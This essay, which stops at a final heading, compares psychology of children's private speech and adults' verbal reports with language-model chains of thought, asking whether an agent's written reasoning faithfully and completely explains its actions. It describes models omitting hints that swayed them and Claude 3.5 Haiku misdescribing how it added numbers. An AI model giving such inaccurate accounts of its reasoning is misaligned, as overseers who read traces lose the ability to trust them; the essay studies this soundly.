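# Inner speech in artificial agents as evidence of their reasoning

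## What inner speech is, and what its counterpart in a machine is

Inner speech is silent language that people direct at themselves, as when they rehearse a phone number or go over what they still need to do. *Inner Speech*, a review of the psychology (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015), defines it as the experience of language without audible articulation. Private speech is also self-directed but is spoken out loud, and it is common in young children.

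Some artificial agents now produce something comparable to inner speech. An agent here is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Before or between actions, these agents write sentences for their own later use. The people who build and study them would like to read this text as a record of how the agent plans. Whether they are justified in doing so is an open question. Psychologists have argued about a similar one since the 1920s, which is whether a child's muttering serves any purpose.

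### Speech for oneself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) identifies two features of silent inner speech. It involves a natural language, such as English or American Sign Language, and it is often open to introspection, which gives each person a way of knowing their own inner speech that nobody else has. Philosophers disagree about how it relates to thought. Some hold that it only expresses a thought that already exists in another form. Others hold that it can be part of the reasoning itself, as when a person doing a long sum repeats "six" to themselves until they need the number again.

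The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in *Thinking and Speaking*, gave the most influential account of where inner speech comes from. Children first use speech to talk with other people. Part of this speech then splits off, and they begin to talk aloud to themselves as they had talked to others. Around school age this self-talk "goes underground" and becomes inner speech. Vygotsky was arguing against the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who had first described children's talking aloud to themselves and named it egocentric speech. According to Vygotsky, Piaget held that egocentric speech has no useful function, and that it accompanies what the child is doing and withers as the child learns to converse. Vygotsky responded by putting obstacles in children's way, for instance by leaving out a pencil of the colour they needed, and the share of egocentric speech almost doubled. He thought one boy's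 remark was unmistakably more than a by-product of what the boy was doing. The boy, aged five and a half, was drawing a streetcar when his pencil point broke. He muttered "It's broken", took up watercolours, and went on to draw a broken streetcar after an accident.

Kohlberg, Yaeger and Hjertholm (1968), in *Private Speech*, found that Piaget sometimes treated egocentric speech as a failed attempt to communicate and sometimes as speech with no function at all. They preferred the name "private speech" because "egocentric" assumes Piaget's explanation. Their four studies favoured Vygotsky's account of its development, in which private speech rises before it falls. Piaget (1962), in *Comments on Vygotsky's critical remarks*, eventually agreed that egocentric speech is the starting point of inner speech, but still insisted that young children fail to separate their own viewpoint from other people's.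 Gregory, a philosopher cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has questioned Vygotsky's evidence that egocentric speech turns into inner speech.

### How a language model writes

Most agents that write to themselves use a language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. One run of the network through all its layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. When the network produces "key" in "fetch the red key", its input already contains "fetch the red".

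During each pass, the layers compute long lists of numbers called activations, which make up the network's internal states. Later passes can reuse the internal states from earlier tokens, so they can draw on more than the words alone. Each pass uses thousands of numbers to choose a token but outputs only that one token.

A chain of thought is text that a language model writes in this way before its answer. The term spread through a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who left open whether a network that produces such text is really reasoning. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that their title omits this caution and says that the method "elicits reasoning". A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well.

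Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the process in two steps. From an input $x$ the model $M$ first draws a chain of thought $c$, and then it draws an answer $\hat{y}$:

$$c \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c)$$

The $x$ in the second expression is easy to overlook, but it causes much of the difficulty in using a chain of thought as evidence of reasoning. The model still has the original input as well as the chain of thought when it answers, so the answer can depend on the input directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents this as two routes to the answer, one from the prompt through the chain of thought and a shortcut directly from the prompt. A model can still write a plausible chain of thought when it takes the shortcut.

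In an agent the output is an action, and the part that turns observations, and any text the agent has written, into an action is the policy. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which deals with policies that write before they act, sets out what it would take to rule the shortcut out. The observation $o$, the written steps $z_1$ to $z_K$ and the action $a$ would have to form a chain:

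$$o \to z_1 \to z_2 \to \dots \to z_K \to a$$

Each step depends only on the one before it, so the observation can affect the action only through the words. This isn't guaranteed in an ordinary language model, where the action can depend directly on anything earlier in the text.

### The red key

Take a small case. An agent has to get through a locked door, and a red key and a blue key lie on the floor. The agent writes "fetch the red key first", and then it fetches the red key. Someone who reads the trace, the stored text of that episode, will probably conclude that the agent worked out what it needed and acted on the result. That conclusion runs four questions together:

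- Does writing the sentence improve performance?
- Does the sentence affect the action?
- Is it a true account of why the agent acted?
- Does it leave out anything that mattered?

If the agent gets through the door more often when it can write, it may be acting on the words. It may also be benefiting from the several extra forward passes that writing gives the network before it has to move, in which case a row of dots might have helped just as much. Better performance therefore does not show that the content of the sentence affects the action. The content can also affect the action without improving performance, for example if the agent writes "fetch the blue key first" and does so, but the blue key does not fit the door.

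An experimenter can test whether the agent's text influences its actions by changing "red" to "blue" in the text and watching which key the agent picks up. If it now picks up the blue key, the text affects the action, but it may still be a false account of why the agent acts. A reader takes the original sentence to mean that the agent fetches the red key to open the door. But if training rewarded the agent so often for picking up red things that it writes this sentence whenever a red key is in view, even when the door is already open, then the lock is not why it fetches the key.

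If that fault were repaired, the agent would write the sentence only when a locked door was in its way and the key fit. Even then, the sentence could be incomplete. Suppose both keys fit, and the agent fetches the red one instead of the blue one only because a sign on the wall reads "use red". Its sentence is correct but doesn't mention the sign.

A trace is *faithful* if it correctly states the factors and steps that produced the answer or action. It is *complete* if it includes every factor and step that mattered to the result. The sentence in the room with the sign is faithful but incomplete. A trace can also be complete but unfaithful, if it lists everything that mattered and adds a reason that played no part.

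Researchers define faithfulness differently, so the same trace can meet one definition and fail another. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions: completeness, causal relevance (negating a stated step must change the answer), causal dependence (the conclusion must rest on the stated reasoning) and soundness (the reasoning must meet the relevant standards, such as logic). It does not treat soundness as a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. *RFEval* (2026) requires only that the text hold one consistent position from start to finish and that changing the reasoning change what follows.

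There is a good argument for also requiring an account to be complete. Someone who read the key agent's trace without knowing about the sign would predict that the agent will also fetch the red key in the next room, and might be wrong. Zaman and Srivastava object that any account in ordinary language has to compress what a network does, so it must omit something, and this does not make it false. They also found a practical way to distinguish omissions from false accounts. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, kept the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, and checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, mentioned it in at least one of sixteen attempts nearly 90% of the time. When the hint was in the question's metadata or took the form of black squares beside an option, further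 attempts hardly helped. So only some of the omissions look like compression. A mention in one attempt doesn't help a reader who has only one of the other fifteen, but the result is a reason to distinguish incomplete accounts from false ones, because writing more may fix an omission but will not fix a false account.

If faithfulness and effect are kept apart, a trace can also be faithful without affecting what the agent does. The network might settle on the red key from the camera image alone, then produce both the movement and a correct sentence about it. The agent would still fetch the key if the sentence were deleted. Piaget thought of children's talk in a similar way, as a commentary that runs alongside the activity. Barez and colleagues would not call such a trace faithful, because the action does not depend on it. An accurate commentary might be enough for someone who only wants to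 know why the agent went for the red key. But nothing ensures that the commentary stays accurate, since further training could change what the agent does and leave the sentence as it was.

### Hidden speech and readable text

No one can observe another person's inner speech. In their 2023 review, *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, Fernyhough and Borghi describe self-report as the most direct way to study it, but warn that people's answers may reflect their preconceptions about what sort of mind they have. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), Vygotsky proposed studying private speech instead, which in his theory serves the same function as inner speech but is audible. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough are wary of this substitution, because a silent child may be using inner speech all the time, and a child who often talks aloud may do so because little of that speech has become internal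 yet.

Researchers can study an agent's text directly, because the computer can store every token. In that respect it is closer to private speech than to inner speech, and some of it reads like private speech. In *Private speech*, Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with toy blocks. They added each reply to the input for the next, for twenty replies, and sorted the resulting 509 utterances into ten categories from research on children. The mix of categories correlated at 0.93 with that of children in free play and at 0.01 with that of children who had a set goal and some help. There were no blocks, so the utterances had no actions to guide. The experiment found a similarity in wording, in a model that had learned from human writing and was instructed to play a child.

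The larger difference is that a researcher can return the key agent to the same room, change one word of its text, and run the policy again. Vygotsky could not go back and have the boy with the broken pencil mutter something else, so he could not test whether the remark changed the drawing or whether the broken point led the boy both to make the remark and to draw a wrecked streetcar.

Researchers can examine a model's internal states as well as its text. Barez and colleagues recount a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Its internal states showed a mixture of calculation and something like a lookup table, with one component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues class this account as incomplete, but if the network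 never carried a digit, the account is also false. Researchers can also change internal states while a model runs, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) grades whether models report noticing an "injected thought".

Not everyone has this access. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that a reasoning model's monologue can be invisible to the user. Measuring internal states also requires the network's learned parameters, which many companies keep private. Outsiders studying such a model see only its answer and whatever part of the trace the company chooses to show.

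## How talking to oneself helps people plan and control action

Psychologists cannot change one word of what a child mutters and rerun the task, so they study the effects of talking to oneself indirectly. They make a task harder and measure how much more the child talks, or they have a person say something irrelevant during a task and see what the person can no longer do. Evidence from both methods supports the view that people talk to themselves to plan and control their actions, although some of the best-known results now look weaker than they did at first.

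The philosopher Andy Clark (1998), in *Magic Words*, compares words with compasses, maps and slide rules, which are tools that carry out computations or make them easier. Clark describes six ways in which language does this:

- Notes and diaries store what a person would otherwise have to remember.
- Labels simplify the surroundings, as a sign over a shop saves people from having to look inside.
- A stated plan coordinates people, and saves each of them from deciding afresh at every step.
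- An idea that one person reached by an unusual route can pass in words to someone who never took that route.
- Instructions that people repeat to themselves keep their attention on the part of a task that matters.
- Thoughts in written form are easier to inspect, compare and rearrange.

Passing on ideas happens in groups, but the other five could all help a single person who talks or writes to themselves. The evidence for them is uneven.

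### Keeping a goal in mind

People often repeat things to themselves to avoid forgetting them. In the standard model that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe, working memory (the short-term memory used during a task) includes a store for speech sounds. Its contents fade within a second or two unless the person rehearses them in something very like inner speech. Two findings suggest that this store holds sounds. People remember fewer words from a list if the words take longer to say, and they confuse words that sound alike, even when they read the words instead of hearing them.

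Researchers use articulatory suppression to find out whether a task depends on silent verbal rehearsal. Participants repeat a sound or a word during the task, which makes it hard to say anything else silently. Because any second task is a distraction, careful experiments also include a comparison task without words, such as tapping.

In the Luria hand test, an examiner makes a series of hand positions, such as a fist, the edge of the hand and a flat palm, and the participant copies the series from memory. Psychologists had regarded the test as nonverbal, and some recommended it for children with language impairments. In an experiment that Fernyhough and Borghi cite, 21 university students watched series of two to six positions. They scored an average of 11.2 out of 15 when they had nothing else to do, and 10.0 when they tapped a pattern of red marks while watching, which was not a significant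 drop. When they repeated vowels instead, they scored 6.8. The experimenters asked nine of the students how they had remembered the positions. All nine had named them after rock, paper, scissors, calling the edge of the hand "scissors" even though it doesn't look like scissors.

Planning also requires people to remember a goal or a rule. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the experimenter changes the rule without warning. *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge* describes an experiment in which Dunbar and Sussman combined this test with a second task. After the first rule change, participants under articulatory suppression made more errors by continuing to use the old rule, while those who had to listen for tones did not. The participants under suppression probably lost track of the rules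 because they could not use inner speech.

Clark's example of memory is mostly about aids outside the head, but Vygotsky thought people could internalise such aids. In the talk *Egocentric Speech in Children and Machines*, Gaskin recounts an experiment by Leontiev in which people aged from five to twenty-seven had to answer questions without using certain colour words. Some had coloured cards as reminders. The cards helped schoolchildren a great deal but made little difference to preschool children or adults. Vygotsky concluded that the adults had replaced the cards with reminders of their own. But the adults may have found the game easy enough to play without any reminders.

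### Directing attention

Vygotsky also thought that words let children pick out what is important in a scene instead of whatever is most striking. In another experiment that Gaskin describes, four- and five-year-olds had to press a different key for each of several pictures. Their fingers hovered, moved halfway to one key and went back to another. When Vygotsky marked each key with a sign, the children stopped hesitating. This fits Clark's point about labels well, but it is only indirect evidence about speech because the labels were on the keys.

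The evidence about speech itself is mostly correlational. Fernyhough and Borghi report that people who say on questionnaires that they often evaluate or encourage themselves in inner speech are better at ignoring distractions, such as arrows that point the wrong way. Differences in intelligence and working memory do not explain this. Still, concentrating well may change how people talk to themselves, rather than the reverse.

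If words direct attention, they might also affect how people sort what they see into categories, but the results are mixed. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, and Russian speakers distinguish two blues more easily when they have different names. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* reports that this advantage disappeared when Winawer and colleagues gave participants a verbal task to do at the same time. Mongolian speakers, who also have two words for blue, showed a similar pattern, and they kept their advantage when the added task was spatial. The speakers had no reason to name the colours, so they seem to have done it automatically.

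Other experiments that Fernyhough and Borghi review found no such effect. Verbal interference did not affect how people named simple objects or understood pictures of actions. Blocking inner speech did not remove wine experts' advantage over novices in recognising the smell of wines. Articulatory suppression does slow people down when deciding whether a word is abstract or concrete, but only for abstract words. Fernyhough and Borghi suggest that inner speech matters most when something is hard to classify or name, which would explain why it seems to do so little for simple objects or for experts in their own field.

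### Breaking a task into steps

A child tying a shoelace has to remember the order of the movements, watch the right part of the lace, and keep going until the knot is done. *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, by Buckner, mentions the rhymes many cultures teach for this, in which the loops are rabbit's ears. Vygotsky thought that speech lets children divide a task into parts and treat each part as a small problem. Adults seem to benefit similarly. In an experiment Fernyhough and Borghi describe, people watched videos and then built simple models, such as a birdhouse, from memory. Articulatory suppression during the video reduced what they remembered more than second tasks without language did.

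If children talk to themselves in order to manage a task, they should do so more when the task is harder. Piaget's view gives no reason to expect this. Hewes and Evans (1978), whom Gaskin cites, found that egocentric speech made up a larger share of children's talk as difficulty increased, as did several other researchers. But a task can be so hard that talking is no use, and then the child may give up or ask for help. Private speech should therefore be most common on tasks that a child can only just manage.

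Fernyhough and Fradley (2005), in *Private Speech on an Executive Task*, tested this prediction with 46 children aged five and six. In puzzles called the Tower of London, the children had to move three coloured balls between three pegs, one at a time, to match a model. In each of two sessions, a week apart, they tried puzzles that needed at least two, three, four and five moves. Private speech followed a curve as the puzzles got harder, rather than simply increasing, as the prediction required. However, the puzzles always came in order from easy to hard, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the curve. Fernyhough and Fradley also expected a larger proportion of self-guiding remarks on the harder puzzles, but did not find it.

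Children who made more self-guiding remarks did better on the puzzles in the same session, but their remarks did not predict how well they would do a week later. In some earlier studies, private speech accompanied failure but predicted later success. Speech could be useful in either case, because children may talk both when they are stuck and when they are working well. Counting remarks therefore can't settle whether the speech helps. Articulatory suppression is a better test. It made children do worse on a task of this kind when they had to plan ahead. On problems of intermediate difficulty, it did most harm to the children who talked to themselves most when they were free to.

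### Combining information from separate systems

A more ambitious claim is that language lets people combine information that would otherwise stay in separate systems. It comes from experiments on how animals and people find their bearings. A disoriented rat in a rectangular box searches for hidden food about equally often in the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one. The two corners have the same arrangement of long and short walls, and the rat does not use the markings or smells that would tell them apart. Children under two make the same mistake in a small room with one blue wall, but adults do not.

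Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, suspected that adults succeed because they can put the location into words, such as "left of the blue wall". They tested sixteen students in a white room less than two metres long, with blue cloth over one short wall. Each student watched an experimenter hide keys in a corner, turned round at least ten times with closed eyes, and then pointed to where the keys were. The students usually chose the correct corner, but when they had to repeat recorded newspaper articles word by word as they listened, they chose it and the opposite corner about equally often, as rats do.

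The effort of doing two things at once does not seem to explain this. Another group of sixteen clapped along to a changing rhythm. They did somewhat worse than when they had no second task, but they still favoured the correct corner, and clapping did significantly less harm than repeating speech. Clapping was no easier, since it interfered at least as much as repeating speech did with a separate task of searching for a letter. Most of the students who repeated speech said they had noticed the blue wall, and several had tried to use it and failed. Twelve other students, who only had to remember whether a sticker was behind the blue wall or the white one, did well even while repeating speech. Repeating speech caused trouble only when students had to combine the colour of the wall with the shape of the room.

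Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, pointed out that the instructions in this experiment were very vague. The experimenter had told the students only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. Ratliff and Newcombe repeated the experiment, giving nineteen students the same instructions and another nineteen a full explanation of the task and a practice trial. With the vague instructions, repeating speech reduced the number of correct choices from 3.3 to 2.7 out of four. With the clear instructions, the number went from 3.7 to 3.5, which was not a significant change. They also gave sixteen students a spatial second task, picturing a block letter and classifying its corners one after another. The number fell to 2.1, although this task only required the students to say "yes" or "no".

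These results count strongly against the idea that people need language to combine colour and shape. Ratliff and Newcombe also cite evidence that fish, chickens and monkeys can do it. People may still find language a convenient way to do it, and rely on it when they don't know in advance what they will need to remember. Spelke helped to run the original experiments, but Shusterman, Lee and Spelke (2011) later wrote that the role of language in human navigation "is not clear".

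The disagreement also shows how imprecise verbal interference is as a method. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* warns that it may do more than prevent people from using words, and compares it with talking on the phone while driving, which can impair drivers as badly as alcohol. Even if interference blocked only inner speech, it would block all of it at once, so it can indicate that a person was using words but not which words.

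### Telling oneself what one already knows

It is not obvious how talking to oneself could help, and Fernyhough and Borghi call this a paradox. On a common view of language, a speaker gives a listener information the listener lacks. But people who talk to themselves are both speaker and listener, so they should already know whatever they have to say.

Fernyhough and Borghi answer that people use speech to influence what others do as well as to pass on information. A parent who says "slowly" to a child pouring milk isn't telling the child anything new about milk. If inner speech grows out of such exchanges, as Vygotsky held, it can regulate behaviour without informing anyone. Fernyhough and Borghi also report that addressing oneself by name improves self-control and helps dieters choose healthy food, which fits this answer. "Anna doesn't need a biscuit" gives Anna no more information about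 biscuits than "I don't need a biscuit", so extra information can't explain why she might find the first sentence easier to obey.

People may also sometimes really inform themselves by talking to themselves. Someone who keeps repeating a phone number is reminding themselves of a number they would otherwise forget within seconds. And if Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues are even partly right, the phrase "left of the blue wall" can combine information about shape from one brain system with information about colour from another.

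Self-directed speech can regulate an action without informing an observer about the reasoning behind it. When someone pouring milk tells themselves "slowly", they are giving an instruction, which is neither true nor false. It can change how they pour, but it doesn't describe why they are pouring or how they judge when to stop.

### Condensed speech

Even when inner speech expresses a plan, it may leave out most of the plan. Vygotsky claimed that as speech moves inward it keeps the predicate, which is what someone says about a thing, and drops the subject, which is the thing itself. He compared this to people at a tram stop, who say "Coming" when the tram appears rather than "The tram that we are waiting for is coming", because they all know what they are talking about. People who talk to themselves always know what they are talking about, so they can nearly always leave out the subject. Psychologists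 call this shortening condensation.

The words that remain can also take on private meanings. In Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's example, "interview" might stand for an appointment and the worry, hopes and preparation that go with it. In Fernyhough's 2004 model, inner speech is normally condensed and expands into fuller sentences when a person is under stress or has a hard problem to solve. Condensation would also make inner speech very fast. Gaskin cites Korba's (1990) estimate that it would run to about 4,000 words a minute if written out in full.

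It is less certain how often people's inner speech is condensed like this. People report condensation in questionnaires, but Fernyhough and Borghi note that studies that sample people's thoughts during the day have not always found good evidence of it. In these studies, as Langland-Hassan explains in the overview *Inner Speech*, participants carry a beeper that goes off at random and note what was in their mind just before the beep. In one such study, people reported inner speech about a quarter of the time on average, but some had it almost constantly and others hardly ever. It is unclear how far to trust either kind of report, because preconceptions may shape questionnaire answers, and someone who has to write down a fragment like "coming" may turn it into a full sentence without noticing.

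### From useful words to a readable plan

If people use words to direct their actions, someone who could hear those words might be able to work out the plan. A child who says "green one, then red" while working on the Tower of London puzzle gives a listener a good idea of the next two moves. People have the same reason to want to read the text that an artificial agent writes for itself.

But words can help with a task without describing it fully or accurately. The students who called the edge of the hand "scissors" remembered the series better because of it, yet someone who heard only "rock, scissors, paper" would make the wrong movement. When repeating vowels made these names hard to use, the students still scored 6.8 out of 15. They must also have been relying on something the names don't describe, perhaps the feel of the movements. Similarly, a rhyme about rabbit's ears can help a child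 tie a shoelace, but it leaves out nearly everything the child's fingers have to do.

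## How accurately people's words report their own thinking

Psychologists have often asked people to describe their thinking, which people are not trying to do when they say "rock, scissors, paper" to remember a series of hand positions. Psychologists have disagreed about whether to believe these descriptions. For much of the twentieth century, behaviourists dismissed them as introspection, which they thought might suggest ideas for research but could not confirm them.

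### Thinking aloud during a task

Ericsson and Simon (1980) made the strongest case for trusting people's reports in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They pointed out that even behaviourists relied on what people said in experiments, such as "yes" when a shape matched a rule, so it made little sense to reject whatever else people said on the way to an answer. In protocol analysis, the method they defended, people think aloud while they work on a task. Researchers then compare the transcript, called a protocol, with the different ways of doing the task.

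The method assumes a simple model of memory. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time, and the person can report these directly. They have to retrieve anything else from long-term memory or work it out. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization by how much people must do before they speak:

- At Level 1, people say aloud what is already in their minds as words, such as a number they are repeating to themselves.
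- At Level 2, they put into words something they were thinking of in another form, such as a picture.
- At Level 3, they do something further with their thoughts, such as selecting or explaining them. Drivers who have to report every hazard must keep checking whether what they see is a hazard.

Thinking aloud involves only Levels 1 and 2. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives the example of someone who multiplies 24 by 36 and says "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". A listener would need to know the problem to make much sense of these remarks, but could then match nearly every one to a step. Six times 4 is 24, so the person carries the 2. Six times 2, plus the carried 2, is 14, which gives 144, and 30 times 24 is 720.

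Ericsson and Simon compare these fragments with the condensed inner speech that Vygotsky described. Explaining a method to someone else is more like ordinary conversation, because speakers have to expand their thoughts into sentences a listener can follow. This may push them towards more orderly methods, which are easier to describe. They would then accurately describe a method they would not have used in silence.

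People who explain themselves after a task also have to remember what they did. If the task was short and the question comes at once, some of their thoughts may still be in short-term memory. But after a long series of problems, people asked "How did you do these tasks?" may generalise from the few they remember, or describe how one ought to do them. Someone who answers "yes" to a leading question such as "Did you use X as a subgoal?" may not be remembering anything. An unprompted statement that they were trying to get X first is better evidence.

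If thinking aloud changed how people think, what they said would be a poor guide to their silent thinking. In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined the results of 94 studies to test whether thinking aloud affects performance. The review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* reports that performance did not change when people only voiced their thoughts, but improved when they also had to give further information, such as explanations. It adds that the effect may depend on the task. The 2011 result supports Ericsson and Simon's distinction between voicing thoughts and explaining them. It is less informative about accuracy, because people who perform normally while thinking aloud may still leave out much of their thinking.

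Evidence of accuracy has to come from comparing what people say with what they do. Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed to show a conflict between the two while people were still doing the task. In this study, by Verplanck and Oskamp, people sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated their rule each time. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct or closely related rule on only 48.4% of trials. They seemed to know more than they could say. However, people who don't know the rule will still pick the right pile half the time. If $k$ is the proportion of trials on which they knew the answer, then

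$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.718, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 0.436$$

This is slightly less than 48.4%, so guessing explains the gap. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Protocols leave things out, and the model predicts some of what is missing. An adult who adds 3 and 4 remembers the answer directly and has no intermediate step to report. Longer procedures also become automatic with practice, and their steps then no longer pass through short-term memory. People under a heavy mental load tend to stop talking, so a protocol may contain least where the task is hardest. Ericsson and Simon agree with the psychologist Karl Duncker that a protocol is fairly reliable about what it contains but not about what it omits.

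### Giving reasons afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, were much more pessimistic. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether it could have affected them, nearly everyone said no, often with a worried look.

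In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Learning a related pair doubled how often they gave the expected answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect. These reports did not match the real influence. For some words nobody reported an effect, while for others many more students reported one than the pairs had probably influenced.

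People also reported influences that weren't there. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people judge which causes of their responses are plausible, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the causes themselves, and that they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

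These experiments can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But they admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to give reasons for a choice they had not made. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a double-card trick to swap the chosen photograph for the rejected one, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Independent raters judged the reasons people gave after a swap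 to be just as emotional, specific and certain as their reasons for real choices.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) examined the wording more closely in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, because the raters might have missed subtler differences. They gave 80 people four seconds for each of fifteen choices between photographs of faces, and swapped the chosen photograph in three of them. After removing the 27.5% of swaps that people noticed and a few unusable recordings, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. They counted different kinds of words and compared meanings statistically, and found very few differences between the two sets. One participant praised the "very big and beautiful" eyes of a face they had just turned down.

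When people explain a choice they never made, they can't be remembering it. Their explanations look almost the same as explanations of real choices, so a reader can't tell from the wording whether an explanation comes from memory. A true account and an invented one may sound alike, so this doesn't prove that people also invent their reasons for real choices.

### Causes and the contents of attention

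Ericsson and Simon reply that Nisbett and Wilson asked for information people never had. The effect of position on the choice of stockings shows up only across many people's choices. No shopper compared their choice with what they would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order, so they had no comparison to remember. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do, and some of the intermediate results of their thinking. According to Ericsson and Simon, this is what short-term memory holds. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar argument about the stockings. It argues that psychologists have treated the causes of a decision as the target of introspection, when the target should be the process of deciding.

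This reply works well for the stockings. A shopper could correctly report that the last pair seemed the finest, even if it seemed so only because it came last. Her report would accurately describe what she noticed but only partly explain her choice. The reply also limits what such reports are good for, however. To predict which pair she would choose if the shop reversed the order, someone would need to know about the effect of position, which her report omits.

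The reply also doesn't explain why people were so sure of themselves. The shoppers could have said they didn't know whether position had affected them. Instead they said it hadn't, which is a claim about causes, and for many of them it was probably false. Ericsson and Simon reasonably don't expect people to know when a question goes beyond what they can remember, but this means a listener can't rely on people to say when they are guessing.

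Both sides discuss an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold both at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention it. Those who did not mention it said the solution had come all at once, so the hint may have passed through short-term memory too briefly for them to report it.

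But Maier also gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and denied that the swinging cord had. Forgetting can explain why they left out the real hint, but not why they named a false one. To explain that, Ericsson and Simon have to say that people fill gaps in memory by inference, which is close to Nisbett and Wilson's view.

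Choice blindness is harder to dismiss on the grounds that people were asked about causes. If someone picked a face because they liked its smile, they were probably paying attention to the smile only moments before they gave their reasons. Ericsson and Simon could answer that new information quickly displaces what is in short-term memory, and that people can easily describe the photograph in their hand without remembering anything. That may be right, but it would mean that people can replace a memory with an invention almost immediately without noticing. This is a good reason to prefer reports made during a task. The experiments don't count against those reports, because nobody was thinking aloud while choosing.

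### Checking reports against behaviour

It seems more useful to ask when a particular report is right than whether people can introspect in general. Answering this requires a measure that doesn't depend on the person's words and that applies to the same problem they are describing, because an average over many problems could hide the ones on which the report was wrong.

Siegler and Stern (1998) used solution times in this way. They gave second graders arithmetic problems with a shortcut, such as 18 + 5 − 5, where a child who sees that the fives cancel doesn't need to calculate. On each problem they recorded how long the child took and how the child explained the answer. Calculating takes longer, so a very fast answer is a sign that the child used the shortcut. Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they reported using it. During that time, they answered quickly but still described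 adding and subtracting, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one.

When all the problems allowed the shortcut, 80% of the children reported it within five problems of first using it. Their explanations were therefore a fair guide to which method they ended up with, but a poor guide to when they discovered it. Siegler and Stern conclude that children can discover a strategy without being aware of it. However, solution times alone can't rule out that some children were aware of the shortcut but couldn't yet put it into words, or thought that an adult would rather hear about calculating.

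Average solution times can be misleading too, and asking people how they solved a problem can reveal the mistake. Psychologists once thought that young children add by counting up from the larger number, so that for 3 + 6 they think "6, 7, 8, 9". If so, solution times should increase steadily with the smaller number, and studies in Europe and North America found that they did. Siegler (1987) also asked children how they had solved each problem, and found that they used several methods and counted up from the larger number on only about a third of problems. When he separated the problems by reported method, the smaller number predicted solution times well where children said they had counted up in this way, and much less well elsewhere.

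It is harder to test whether a report is complete. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Wilson in which people learned to sort items into a category and wrote down the rule they were using. A week later, they sorted the items again using only what they had written, and people who had never seen the experiment sorted them using the same written rules. The two groups agreed with each other more closely than the first group agreed with their own original sorting. This suggests that the first group had originally known something they did not write down, although the differences were small.

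Wilson's procedure tests a report without any access to the person's thinking. If the report contains everything that mattered, someone else should be able to follow it and get the same results. Matching results don't prove that the report is complete, since a person who sorted the items by remembering examples could still write down a rule that happened to fit. Ericsson and Simon also suggest that the instructions may have made the rules incomplete. The rules averaged only about eight words, and people might have written more if Wilson had asked for more than a rule.

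### How much thinking uses words

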